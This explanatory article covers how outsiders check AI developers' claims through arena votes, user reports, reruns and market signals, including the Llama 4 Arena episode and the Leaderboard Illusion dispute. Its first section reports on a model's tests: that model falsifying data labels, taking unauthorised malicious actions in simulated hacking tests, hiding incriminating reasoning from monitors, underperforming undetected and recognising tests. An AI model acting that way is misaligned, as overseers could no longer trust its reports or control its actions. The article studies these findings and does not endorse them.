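# Checking AI developers' claims with crowd votes, user reports, independent reruns and market signals

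## What developers claim and how outsiders can check it

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build most of the widely used AI models. When one of them releases a new model, it usually publishes an announcement with the model's scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) and a longer document called a system card, which covers the model's risks and the company's tests for them. Customers and governments rely on both, but in most cases the company has run many of the tests itself and chosen which results to publish.

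People outside the company can also check its statements by voting on the model's answers, complaining about them, repeating the tests, having an expert read the output, or looking at what happens once the public has the model. This evidence varies a lot in quality and bears more directly on what a model can do than on whether it is safe.

### A launch in September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The launch post, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, calls it "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". "Aligned" means, roughly, that a model does what people intend and keeps within the limits they set. The post reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. OpenAI also tested whether a model with a difficult or impossible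 task would go beyond the target its testers had authorised. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the public product, did so 48% of the time, and Astra did so 0% of the time. The post includes praise from Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3.

A companion page, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), lists seven points. Most are improvements, such as better resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals), but two raise concerns. Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach the level of hacking ability the company labels Critical. It is also harder to monitor than its predecessor, because it has more control over its chain of thought (the reasoning text it produces before an answer) and is less likely to put incriminating information there.

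So a single launch contained test scores, a comparison with every other model in the world, an endorsement, a statement about what the model does not do, and some unwelcome news. Checking these claims requires different kinds of evidence.

### "It can" and "it will not"

A capability claim is a developer's statement that a model can do something or does it better than other models. A safety claim is a developer's statement that a model will not do something harmful or that the risk of it doing so is low.

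A single success is enough to show that a model can do something. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that its new models had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Formalising a proof means writing it so that a computer can check every step. If the checker accepts the file and the theorem stated in it is the right one, the proof is correct, however many other attempts failed. The file can't confirm the 30 hours or how much help the models had. To show that a model is better than others, all of them must be tested on the same tasks under the same conditions.

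A claim that a model "will not" do something covers every use that matters, and a clean test record supports it only weakly. Suppose a model fails at a true rate *p*, and testers do *n* independent runs. The chance that they see no failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A thousand clean runs are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%, which would produce about 30,000 failures over ten million uses.

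Before GPT-6 Astra launched, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, put it through a simulated research task. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Apollo had given Astra only 100 runs too, it would have had about an 84% chance of seeing no falsification.

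The arithmetic also holds only for uses that resemble the test. OpenAI's 0% came from hacking exercises in which the model has to break into a target and retrieve a hidden string. The testers planted a second copy in a neighbouring service that was outside the assignment and easier to attack. OpenAI cautioned in the system card that a zero on this test is limited evidence about other tasks. The card also reports higher rates from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, which built simulated hacking challenges where internet access seemed to be on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise, such as slipping harmful code into an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 (0.4%). All of these actions were simulated, and Astra's reasoning often raised that possibility, but the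 institute did not know how far this affected its behaviour. If Astra attacked only when it had correctly recognised the simulation, the 12% is much weaker evidence of danger. All three results bear on roughly the same claim, that Astra stays within its authorised scope, but none of them is the rate in ordinary use.

Some claims about ability, like safety claims, are hard to confirm by testing. One example is the claim that a model cannot help an amateur build a weapon. If the model fails to do so in a test, the test may have been poor, or the model may have deliberately underperformed. OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed to underperform, could do so without its monitors noticing.

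### Why developers' own tests fall short

Developers choose the tests they report. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page from November 2026, compares the model with its rivals on 14 benchmarks. A Google model leads on one of them, a test of business workflows. Readers need the notes under the table to interpret the scores. On one cybersecurity benchmark, each company's scores come from different tasks, so they aren't directly comparable. Anthropic ran the robotics benchmark internally. Three of the scores in Fable's column belong to Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model without Fable's strong safeguards and is available only to approved organisations. Eight days after Fable's release, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim to beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5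 points at 5% of the cost, on a benchmark that is missing from Anthropic's table.

The developer also chooses the prompts, tools, computing budget and scoring rules for a test. Engineers call the software part of this setup a harness. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the same model scores 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one adapted to OpenAI's systems. The standard harness carries forward the notes a model saves. The adapted one also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long sessions. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, ARC Prize published both figures on launch day.

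Both figures are correct. OpenAI had defended its choice of settings in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). On one of the games, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could retain its reasoning. The complaint is fair, since a test that discards a model's reasoning will understate what customers can get from the model. But the 99.9% is then a score for Astra combined with OpenAI's setup, and comparing it with a rival's score from the standard harness will mislead readers. Effort settings can also change safety figures. The launch post gives Sol's rate of unauthorised attacks as 48%, while the system card gives 55.4% at maximum reasoning effort for what appears to be the same test.

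Developers can also mislead through selective publication. A company that runs twenty tests and publishes only the best five results gives readers too high an opinion of the model, even if every published result is true. This is selection bias, the distortion that arises when people keep or see only some of the results. OpenAI did disclose bad news about Astra, publishing both the UK institute's findings and its own worries about monitoring, but it later revised what it had published. Six days after launch, it expanded its remarks on the limits of the alignment tests and removed a comparison chart "to reduce confusion". Thirteen days after that, it corrected the health scores because someone had misconfigured the test.

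Developers have real reasons to do the work themselves:

- Access. To estimate how Astra would behave at work, OpenAI replayed 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, with each model picking up from the same point. The replay needed private code and an unreleased model. Apollo, by contrast, had three days, and never saw the chain of thought of GPT-5.6 Sol.
- Cost. The standard run of ARC-AGI-3 on Astra came to about $26,000, for one model on one benchmark.
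- Confidentiality. Full details of a hacking test could help attackers, and a published test can leak into the training data of the next model.
- Expertise. The company knows which settings its model needs, which was OpenAI's point in July.

These are good arguments for letting developers test. They are much weaker as arguments for letting nobody else do it.

### Ordinary users as auditors before chatbots

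Outsiders were checking software in this way well before chatbots, and researchers call it an *algorithm audit*. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) quotes a definition in which someone repeatedly queries an algorithm and infers from the output how it works and what effects it may have. Researchers have done this with automated queries, fake accounts and crowds of testers hired online. Each method needs someone with technical skill to organise it.

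*Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes audits that had no organiser. In the best-known case, a researcher named Madland posted a picture on Twitter of himself and a Black colleague whose face Zoom had failed to recognise. Twitter's software cropped the picture so that only Madland remained. He posted that too, and other users began uploading their own photographs as evidence for or against the claim that the software favoured white faces. Twitter replied that it had tested the software for bias before using it. Shen and colleagues concluded that the tests had missed the problem because people used the software in ways the team had not foreseen.

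They found the same pattern elsewhere. One company spent months removing racial and gender bias from a system that writes captions for images, and learned only after release that it labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches". Testers may lack the background to recognise a fault, or the fault may appear only in a setting nobody thought to simulate. They describe four stages in a full everyday audit, though many audits stop before the last one. Somebody notices a fault, others hear of it, the group forms and tests hypotheses, and ideally the company repairs the system.

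The study also has a selection problem, because it covers only cases that attracted attention. These cases show that users can find problems a company has missed, but they don't show how often users raise false alarms. Cropping was also easy to check, since anyone could upload a photograph and show everyone the result. A single screenshot of a chatbot's answer proves less, because the answer can differ between attempts and depends on a conversation that others usually can't see.

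### Where outside evidence comes from now

Users are still the largest source of outside evidence. An arena is a public site where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site ranks models by these votes. A user report is an unsolicited account of how a model behaved, posted on a forum or sent to the company as a complaint. In a rerun, someone outside the company repeats a developer's test, which also requires access to the model, the test questions and a budget. When an output can be checked without knowing how it was produced, as a proof can, experts can check it directly, and who ran the model matters little.

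Market signals are less direct. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, so the price can be read as the probability of that event. A model's share of total usage and its developer's share price also reflect people's opinions of the model. Records of real use, such as stored conversations, show what happened outside tests. There are usually too many for people to read, so a judge model, a language model that grades or labels the output of other models, sorts them. Some developers also give an outside reviewer access to internal data or unreleased models. The public can't see this material, so it has to take part of the reviewer's verdict on trust.

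Four questions help in judging any of this evidence.

1. Was the tested model the one people get? Companies often have several variants of a model, and the public product has safeguards around it. Fable 5.2 passes many questions about biology and cybersecurity to less capable models. OpenAI's boundary tests went the other way and left the production safeguards off.
2. Which uses does the evidence cover, and out of how many? The number of uses in which an event could have occurred is the denominator, and without it a count gives no rate. In OpenAI's replay of staff tasks, Astra drew 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol drew 73, out of 54,218 tasks each. Those are proper rates (0.063% and 0.135%), but for OpenAI's engineers, and the company itself warned against reading them as a measure of safety among customers. A hundred angry posts have no denominator at all.
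3. Did the measure track the thing claimed? Long answers tend to score higher on HealthBench, a test of medical advice, whether or not they are more useful. OpenAI therefore deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 on the version for clinicians. A model that recognises a test is a harder problem. Apollo found remarks to that effect in the reasoning of about half of Astra's runs at maximum effort, and thought that low rates of misbehaviour were for that reason, and because it had so little time, no substantial evidence either way.
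4. Who could gain by bending it? The developer is the obvious suspect, but rivals can vote in arenas, traders can hold a position in the market they are moving, and an angry customer may want a refund. Organisations that run benchmarks have interests too, since a mention in a major launch is good publicity. ARC Prize got one from OpenAI in September, and published the 62.7% anyway.

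## Meta's Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

On 5 April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone can download and run. The announcement included a score that would have ranked it second on Chatbot Arena, which ranks chatbots by public vote, but the score came from a different variant that Meta had not released. Outsiders discovered this within days, and a week after the launch the downloadable model ranked 32nd.

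The votes came from Chatbot Arena, which became LMArena in 2025 and is now called Arena. Leading developers cite its scores. The Llama 4 episode is hard to judge without knowing how Arena produces them.

### From votes to scores

A visitor to Arena types any question and gets answers from two models side by side. The site picks the models and hides their names until the visitor votes. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for the left answer, the right answer, a tie or "both are bad". *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how the site, which opened in 2023, collected its first 240,000 votes. Arena (2026) gives a total of 9.2 million votes across 427 models as of 22 November.

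To turn these battles into a ranking, Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for competitors who meet in pairs. Each model gets a rating R, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the gap between their ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Two models with equal ratings are each predicted to have a 50% chance of winning a matchup. A 100-point lead raises the higher-rated model's chance to 64%, and a 400-point lead gives it ten wins for every loss. Only the differences between ratings affect these predictions, so adding 50 points to every model's rating would not change them.

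R can't be observed directly, so a program estimates it from the votes. For any set of ratings, the formula gives the probability of each vote, and the program looks for the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. If there were only two models and one had won 640 of 1,000 battles, the program would rate it 100 points higher. With hundreds of models, most pairs seldom meet, so the program compares them through the opponents they have in common. Arena also gives more weight to battles between pairs it shows less often, so that frequent pairings don't dominate the ratings.

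In a table Arena published in autumn 2026, an Anthropic model ranks fourth with a score of 1507 ± 6 and a Google model ranks seventeenth with 1489 ± 5. With an 18-point gap, the Anthropic model should win about 52.6% of their battles, according to the formula 1/(1 + 10^(−18/400)). Someone who tried both on a few dozen questions probably couldn't tell which was ahead. Determining that from direct battles alone would take about 1,400 votes that pick a winner.

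The margins are confidence intervals, usually at the 95% level, and reflect how much a score would change with a new sample of votes. If the two errors are independent, the gap is 18 ± 8 points, or a win rate between 51.4% and 53.7%, so the lead is probably real but small. Arena also publishes a rank spread for each model, the range of places compatible with the margins, which is 3 to 10 for the Anthropic model and 9 to 31 for the Google one. Removing a handful of votes can also change which model ranks first, according to work cited by Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*.

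These margins account only for random sampling error. Collecting more votes doesn't correct for a bias that voters share or a misleading label on a model.

A rating also depends on what people ask. Chiang and colleagues used a judge model to compare OpenAI's GPT-4 with Llama 2 70B, an older Meta model, on 30 sample prompts from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on programming Python games and 53% on film recommendations. The two models would have looked closer if visitors had asked for more film recommendations and less help programming games.

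### The week of the launch

Meta's announcement, quoted in the programmer Simon Willison's *llama 4*, credited Maverick with "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". (Elo is the chess rating system that Arena used before Bradley-Terry.) Only Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher. Willison, who writes about new models more or less for a living, missed the words "experimental chat version". His *Initial impressions of Llama 4* put the released Maverick in second place and later carried a correction.

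Other people noticed the difference by using the model. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* recounts that the released version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers voters had seen in Arena battles. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), several testers had reported by 7 April that Maverick did much worse elsewhere than on Arena, even with Meta's recommended instructions.

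Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, said the quality was uneven because Meta had released the models as soon as they were ready, and the services hosting them needed several days to get their implementations right. He also denied a more serious accusation that Meta had trained Llama 4 on test sets (the questions and answers of the benchmarks it would later report). "That's simply not true and we would never do that," he wrote.

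No outside evidence in this episode contradicts the denial, but the denial doesn't bear on the Arena score, because an arena has no fixed set of questions to memorise. A developer who wants a higher score there can tune the model to what voters like, and Meta came close to saying that it did this with the experimental version. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* gives the version's label as "optimized for conversationality", and AiNews quotes a spokesperson who called it a "chat optimized version we experimented with". Meta presented this as ordinary experimentation and said it was looking forward to seeing how developers would customise the public model.

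Arena responded on 8 April with a statement that Willison reproduced. Arena released more than 2,000 of the variant's battles, with prompts, answers and votes, and promised to test the downloadable version. It said Meta's interpretation of Arena's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made clear that it had tuned this variant to appeal to voters. Arena also said it was changing its rules to prevent a repeat.

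The downloadable Maverick entered the ranking a few days later. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reprints an 11 April post in which a user said readers had probably missed the model because they would have to scroll down to 32nd place.

The drop of thirty places may reflect a small difference in score. The Decoder pointed out that scores in that part of the table were often only marginally apart, and that some old models ranked above widely used ones from Anthropic. In the autumn 2026 table, 18 points separate fourth place from seventeenth. The drop still needs an explanation, and early problems at the hosting services are a poor one, because they should have passed. In November 2026 the released Maverick ranked 260th, a few places below Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released in 2024.

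Independent tests that don't rely on human preferences gave mixed results for the released model. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own benchmarks, scored Maverick at 49 on its combined index, ahead of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and behind a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When Artificial Analysis began to accept answers in the form "The best answer is A", Maverick rose to 50 and the smaller Scout model rose from 36 to 43. On Fiction.live's test of long stories, Maverick answered 28.1% of questions correctly at 120,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), compared with 90.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Scout, which Meta advertised as able to handle 10 million tokens, got 15.6%.

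How much Meta is to blame is arguable. As Heise noted, the rules did not forbid customised versions, and the name Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental contained a warning. Arena had also listed the variant among models that people could use. But Meta put the score in the launch announcement of a different model, and one adjective was unlikely to stop readers from assuming that the score belonged to that model.

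### Length, tone and emoji

The published battles show the effects of the tuning. The Decoder found that the experimental Maverick consistently gave longer answers than its opponents, with more formatting and many emoji. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) compared the Arena variant with the public model and found the variant wordier and more enthusiastic, with more bold text and more compliments for the user.

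Arena's researchers had been trying to separate style from substance since August 2024. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, wanted to know why GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high and Claude so low. Their method, style control, adds terms to the Bradley-Terry regression:

log-odds that A beats B = β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …

Here β is a model's strength (one unit is about 174 Arena points), each z is the difference between the two answers in one style feature, and each γ is how much voters reward that feature. For length, z is the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens give 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 0.33, although both pairs differ by 20 tokens.

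The program fits β and γ together. If long answers tend to win no matter which model writes them, the γ for length accounts for that advantage, and β estimates how a model would do against answers of the same length and format. The first version controlled for length, headers, bold text and lists, and length mattered far more than the rest. With all four included, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially.

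The experimental Maverick fell from second place to fifth when style control was switched on. Later that April, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emoji and tone, using a judge model to sort answers into five classes from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. The experimental Maverick dropped again when the regression included these features, as did Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's xAI.

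The fitted coefficients are 0.238 for length, 0.029 for a very positive tone, 0.029 for headers and −0.004 for emoji. So although the emoji made the variant easy to recognise, they seem to have won it almost no votes by themselves. These coefficients are averages over all the models on the site, though, and people may have reacted differently to Maverick's emoji.

Arena now handles other biases in the same way. Since May 2026 its text ranking has included some votes from ordinary one-model chats that the site turns into battles partway through. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that people casting these votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had been answering before. Arena added a term to the regression for each bias.

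Style control has limits that adding more terms won't remove. It can adjust only for features that someone has thought to measure, and the first version didn't measure compliments. It also can't separate padding from thoroughness. An answer to a hard problem may be long because it works through the steps, and when length and quality rise together, the regression may underrate the model. Li and colleagues acknowledged this and proposed randomised trials in which researchers would vary the style themselves.

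Style control also can't turn one model's score into another's. With it on, the experimental Maverick still ranked fifth, far above the released version's 32nd. Ranks are a crude measure, but on this evidence length and formatting account for only a small part of the difference. Some of the rest may be unmeasured style, and some may be real conversational quality that Meta left out of the public release.

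### Do voters prefer correct answers?

Arena's founders, Chiang and colleagues, checked this early on by giving graduate students at Berkeley 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and two weaker models. The students did not know which model had written which answer. They looked facts up online and spent three to five minutes on each battle. They agreed with the original voters in 73% to 83% of cases and with each other in 79% to 90%. The researchers attributed most of the shortfall to voters who had made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

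Inattention of this kind narrows the gaps between models' scores. Voters gave GPT-4-Turbo an 81% win rate against Llama 2 13B, while the two experts gave it 87% and 89%. On Arena's scale, that is a lead of about 250 points instead of 330 to 370. If voters miss errors at random, the better model still ranks higher, but the order can change if many voters favor answers for the same wrong reason.

Findeis and colleagues looked for such shared preferences in Arena's data. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, picked the answer in each pair that showed more of a given trait, and they compared its picks with the human votes. Their measure, strength, is the agreement beyond chance multiplied by the share of battles in which the two answers differ on the trait. It ranges from −1 to 1, with zero meaning no relation.

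Voters reward factual correctness (0.11), but structured formatting (0.17) and length (0.16) predict their choices better. However, a judge model assessed correctness and will have missed some errors. The traits also overlap, since a longer answer has room for more correct facts.

Experts also tend to prefer longer answers. Findeis and colleagues ran the same analysis on data in which two experts and two non-experts had rated the same answers. The strength for length was 0.30 and 0.32 for the experts and 0.37 for both non-experts. It was highest, at 0.38, when OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo served as a fifth rater. Using experts instead of the crowd would reduce the bias a little, but using GPT-4-Turbo would slightly increase it.

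In November 2025 Arena added a separate ranking, Arena Expert, for the most demanding 5.5% of prompts. Arena reports that these prompts separate the models more sharply. People who ask specialist questions are more likely to be able to judge the answers, but Arena selects the prompts for their depth and does not test the voters' expertise.

The largest recent study of the votes' consistency, by Chen and colleagues, analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed in that time. In fourteen pairs that met often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. But among the 2024 votes that picked a winner, the stronger model won as often at the end as at the beginning. Arena's comparisons are therefore fairly stable, which is a strength in a measure that depends on strangers, although a stable preference for long answers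 could produce the same result.

None of this evidence shows how often voters agree with experts about today's leading models. The Berkeley check compared models that differed widely in quality, and agreement is probably lower when two strong answers differ only in a detail that takes five minutes to verify.

The votes are of very little use for checking safety claims. Chiang and colleagues said that their study measured helpfulness and overlooked safety. Voters' preferences may even count against a careful model. In the Findeis analysis, refusing to answer and acknowledging uncertainty each had a strength of −0.05, a small but statistically clear penalty. Training a model to please voters therefore slightly discourages both habits. Soon afterwards, OpenAI saw in a ChatGPT update the problems that training on users' approval can cause.

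### When the tested model is not the released one

Every number in the Llama 4 episode was accurate, including the experimental variant's score of 1417, and people did prefer that variant. The mistake was to apply the result to the model Meta released for free, and recounting the votes could not have exposed that mistake.

The release of the weights exposed the discrepancy. Because anyone could run the public Maverick, users could see that it wrote differently, and Arena could test it in the same kind of battles within days. If the model had been available only through Meta's own servers, Arena would have had to trust Meta about which variant was answering. Most of today's top-ranked models are available only through their developers' servers.

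*Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), Arena's policy as of 30 April, now requires a developer who wants a launch-day score for an unreleased model to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. The release must follow within two weeks. If the two models differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public one. Since September 2025, Arena has also marked scores based on pre-release votes as preliminary until enough new votes come in.

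The fresh votes are probably the stronger protection, because they come from the public version and don't depend on the developer's honesty. The written promise is harder to enforce, because the policy doesn't explain how Arena would detect a difference, and a subtle one could easily be mistaken for noise in the votes. With 1,000 votes, the minimum for a listing, a score can be off by ten points or more in either direction.

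Labels have also become more exact. In December 2025 Arena renamed xAI's grok-4-fast to grok-4-fast-chat to show which variant it was, and Arena's coding ranking includes the name of the harness in one entry for GPT-5.6 Sol. These labels help readers who look at the table, but are less useful to people who see the score in a launch post, as most people did with Maverick's.

This kind of swap would be harder to catch if the claim were about safety. Users noticed within days that Maverick's answers were drier than the ones on Arena. If a developer tested a cautious variant and released a less cautious one, the difference might appear in one conversation in ten thousand, and the user who had it would have nothing to compare it with.

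The rules also let developers test several variants in private and choose which to launch. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) counted 27 variants that Meta tested privately on Arena before Llama 4 came out.

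## The Leaderboard Illusion dispute and experiments in rigging votes

The count of Meta's variants comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a broader study of Arena that Shivalika Singh and twelve colleagues published at the end of April 2025. They argued that Arena gave a few large companies more private tests, battles and data than it gave other developers. LMArena's reply, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, accepted some of the recommendations and disputed several of the numbers. Willison wrote at the time that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by Arena scores.

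Singh and several co-authors worked at Cohere, which builds language models and competes with the companies they criticised. Some of them had submitted five Cohere models to Arena. They disclosed this and explained that the study grew out of it. In November 2024 they asked Arena why one of their models appeared in so few battles, and in the discussions that followed they learned that other developers were testing variants privately.

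"The Leaderboard Illusion" uses data on 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 developers. Most of it came from Arena's own public releases, which leave out private tests. To find those tests, the researchers collected 5,800 battles from the live site between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had built them. Models sometimes get this wrong, so the counts of private tests are approximate.

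### Private tests

Besides Meta's 27 private variants, the researchers found 10 from Google on the main site in those three months. Meta had another 16 in the ranking for models that read images. Reka, a small company, had one, and no university had any. Singh and colleagues wrote that an unstated policy, known to only some developers, let them test variants in private and publish only the best one.

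Arena denied any secrecy or favouritism but did not dispute the figure of 27, which also appears in the abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* as presented at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Arena said that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the system had room for. It added that Cohere itself had tested nine models since January, counting image models, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues put Cohere's total on the main site at four, all submitted as experiments for the study.

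Arena also promised that its next policy would "explicitly state" that every developer may test several variants. This suggests that the old policy was unclear on the point, which was most of Singh and colleagues' complaint.

### What the best of 27 is worth

If a developer submits 27 identical copies of a model, their scores will differ by chance, because different voters judge each copy on different questions and against different opponents. If the developer publishes only the highest score, that score will be higher than the others because of luck.

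The size of this effect follows from the rating formula. With *n* votes in evenly matched battles, the estimated log-odds of winning have a standard error of 2/√*n*. One unit of log-odds is about 174 Arena points, so

standard error ≈ 347/√*n* points

The standard error is 11 points at 1,000 votes and about 6 at 3,000, if we ignore ties and treat the opponents' ratings as known. On average, the highest of 27 independent, normally distributed scores is about two standard errors above the mean. If 27 identical copies of a model each received 3,000 votes, the highest score would therefore be about 13 points too high on average.

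Thirteen points is a small difference in quality. A model with that lead over another would win 51.9% of their matchups. But near the top of the leaderboard, where scores are close together, it can make a difference of several places.

New votes reduce the error because the luck in the old votes doesn't carry over to them. If Arena pools old and new votes, an excess of 13 points shrinks to 13 × 3,000/(3,000 + *m*) after *m* new votes, which is about 8 points after 2,000 and about 1 after 27,000. If Arena discards the old votes, the excess disappears.

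Arena estimated about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 that the formula above gives for 50 copies. Singh and colleagues reported much larger figures from a simulation, but these were not entirely consistent. One passage gives about 100 points for ten variants, and another gives about 50 points for twenty. Arena objected that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers had simply chosen.

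The objection is fair, because nearly all of the simulated gain has to come from real differences between variants. For the best of ten variants to beat the average by 100 points, their scores must have a standard deviation of about 65 points. For the best of twenty to beat it by 50, the standard deviation must be about 27. Chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 6 after 3,000 votes.

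But real variants do differ, since developers make them to compare them. Suppose the true ratings of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points. After 3,000 votes each, the top scorer will appear to be about 42 points better than the average variant. About 38 of those points reflect a lasting preference among voters, and fresh votes would remove only the other 4.

The two sides were partly arguing about different things. They disagreed about how much luck added to the score, and Arena's estimate of that is the better one. Both accept that picking a variant voters like raises the score permanently, but they disagree about whether this is a problem. Arena called it "a good thing", since a benchmark ought to help developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues think much of it amounts to fitting a model to Arena's visitors without making it better in general. More votes can't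 settle this, because the question is whether voters' preferences are a good guide to a model's quality. The experimental Llama 4, for example, would probably have kept its high rank however many people had voted.

Singh and colleagues also tried the strategy on the live site, on a small scale. In March 2025 they submitted the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice, without telling Arena that the copies were identical. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the difference was ordinary noise because the error margins, around 20 points either way, overlapped. That is correct, but a developer who can choose which score to publish still benefits from the noise. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. That gap is a little over twice its standard error, so luck probably doesn't explain all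 of it.

### Battles, data and retired models

Arena decides how often each model appears. In the sample, a single OpenAI or Google model took part in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with at most 22% for a model from xAI, 18% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka. Singh and colleagues estimated that, over the whole period, OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, shared 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source ones shared 8.9%.

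Arena said the true share of open models was 40.9%, and accused the study of leaving out open-weight models such as Llama. When both sides count the same categories, their figures nearly agree, since the study's 29.7% and 8.9% add up to 38.6%. Arena agreed that it shows the best models more often and said this improves the site for visitors. In a post introducing the platform, LMArena said it also shows new models often to collect enough votes on them quickly.

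Arena weights votes to correct the scores for unequal exposure, but some developers still get more data than others. A company that serves its own model to Arena sees every prompt that visitors send to that model. A developer whose model runs on someone else's servers may have only the public data releases, though it can ask for 20% of the data on its own models.

These prompts are useful partly because some of them recur. In Cohere's logs, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. To see what a developer could gain from training on Arena data, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model on equal amounts of material, of which 0%, 30% or 70% came from Arena. They tested the copies against a small Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge. The win rates were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%.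 On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the two copies trained with Arena data did slightly worse than the one without.

Singh and colleagues presented this as a relative gain of up to 112%. Arena answered that ArenaHard is a fixed test with no human votes, so the figure has no bearing on Arena scores. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between the two rankings, but a correlation among existing models doesn't guarantee that a model trained on Arena data would gain as much with human voters. It would probably still gain something, since models usually improve on the kind of questions they were trained on. The experiment can't show whether any company has trained a model this way.

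The last complaint was about retired models. Of the 243 public models, 205 had come to appear in a handful of battles at most, but Arena's published code listed only 47 as retired. Arena had dropped 80% of the proprietary models and 88% to 89% of the open ones, a fairly modest difference.

Retiring a model can affect the ranking because the Bradley-Terry formula gives each model one fixed strength, whatever people ask, while Arena's mix of questions changes over time. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, and a model that leaves early keeps a rating based on the old mix. Singh and colleagues simulated four models and two tasks, with the questions shifting from one task to the other halfway through. Withdrawing one model at that point changed the final order. But they had made the models' performance differ greatly between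 tasks (one beat another 90% of the time on the first task and 20% on the second), so the simulation shows that the problem is possible but gives little indication of its size on Arena.

### First place can depend on two votes

While Arena's critics at Cohere were asking which votes the site collects, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) at MIT and IBM asked how much any single vote matters. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, they looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top-ranked model. There are too many subsets to try them all, so they estimated how strongly each vote affects the gap between two models, deleted the most influential votes and fitted the ranking again to check.

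Deleting two of the 57,477 votes in a public Chatbot Arena dataset was enough to move one version of GPT-4 out of first place and another into it. In both deleted votes, the original runner-up had lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th.

Such upsets matter a lot because, when the program fits the ratings, each vote pulls on a model's rating in proportion to the difference between the result and the predicted chance of winning. If a model has a 95% chance of winning, a win pulls its rating up by 0.05 and a defeat pulls it down by 0.95, which is nineteen times as strong. A visitor who clicks the wrong button in a lopsided battle can therefore distort the ratings more than one who misjudges two equally good models.

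Huang and colleagues ran the same check on other rankings, including two from sport:

| Ranking | Votes or games | Deletions that change first place |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 |
| ATP tennis | 278 | 6 |
| MT-bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 |

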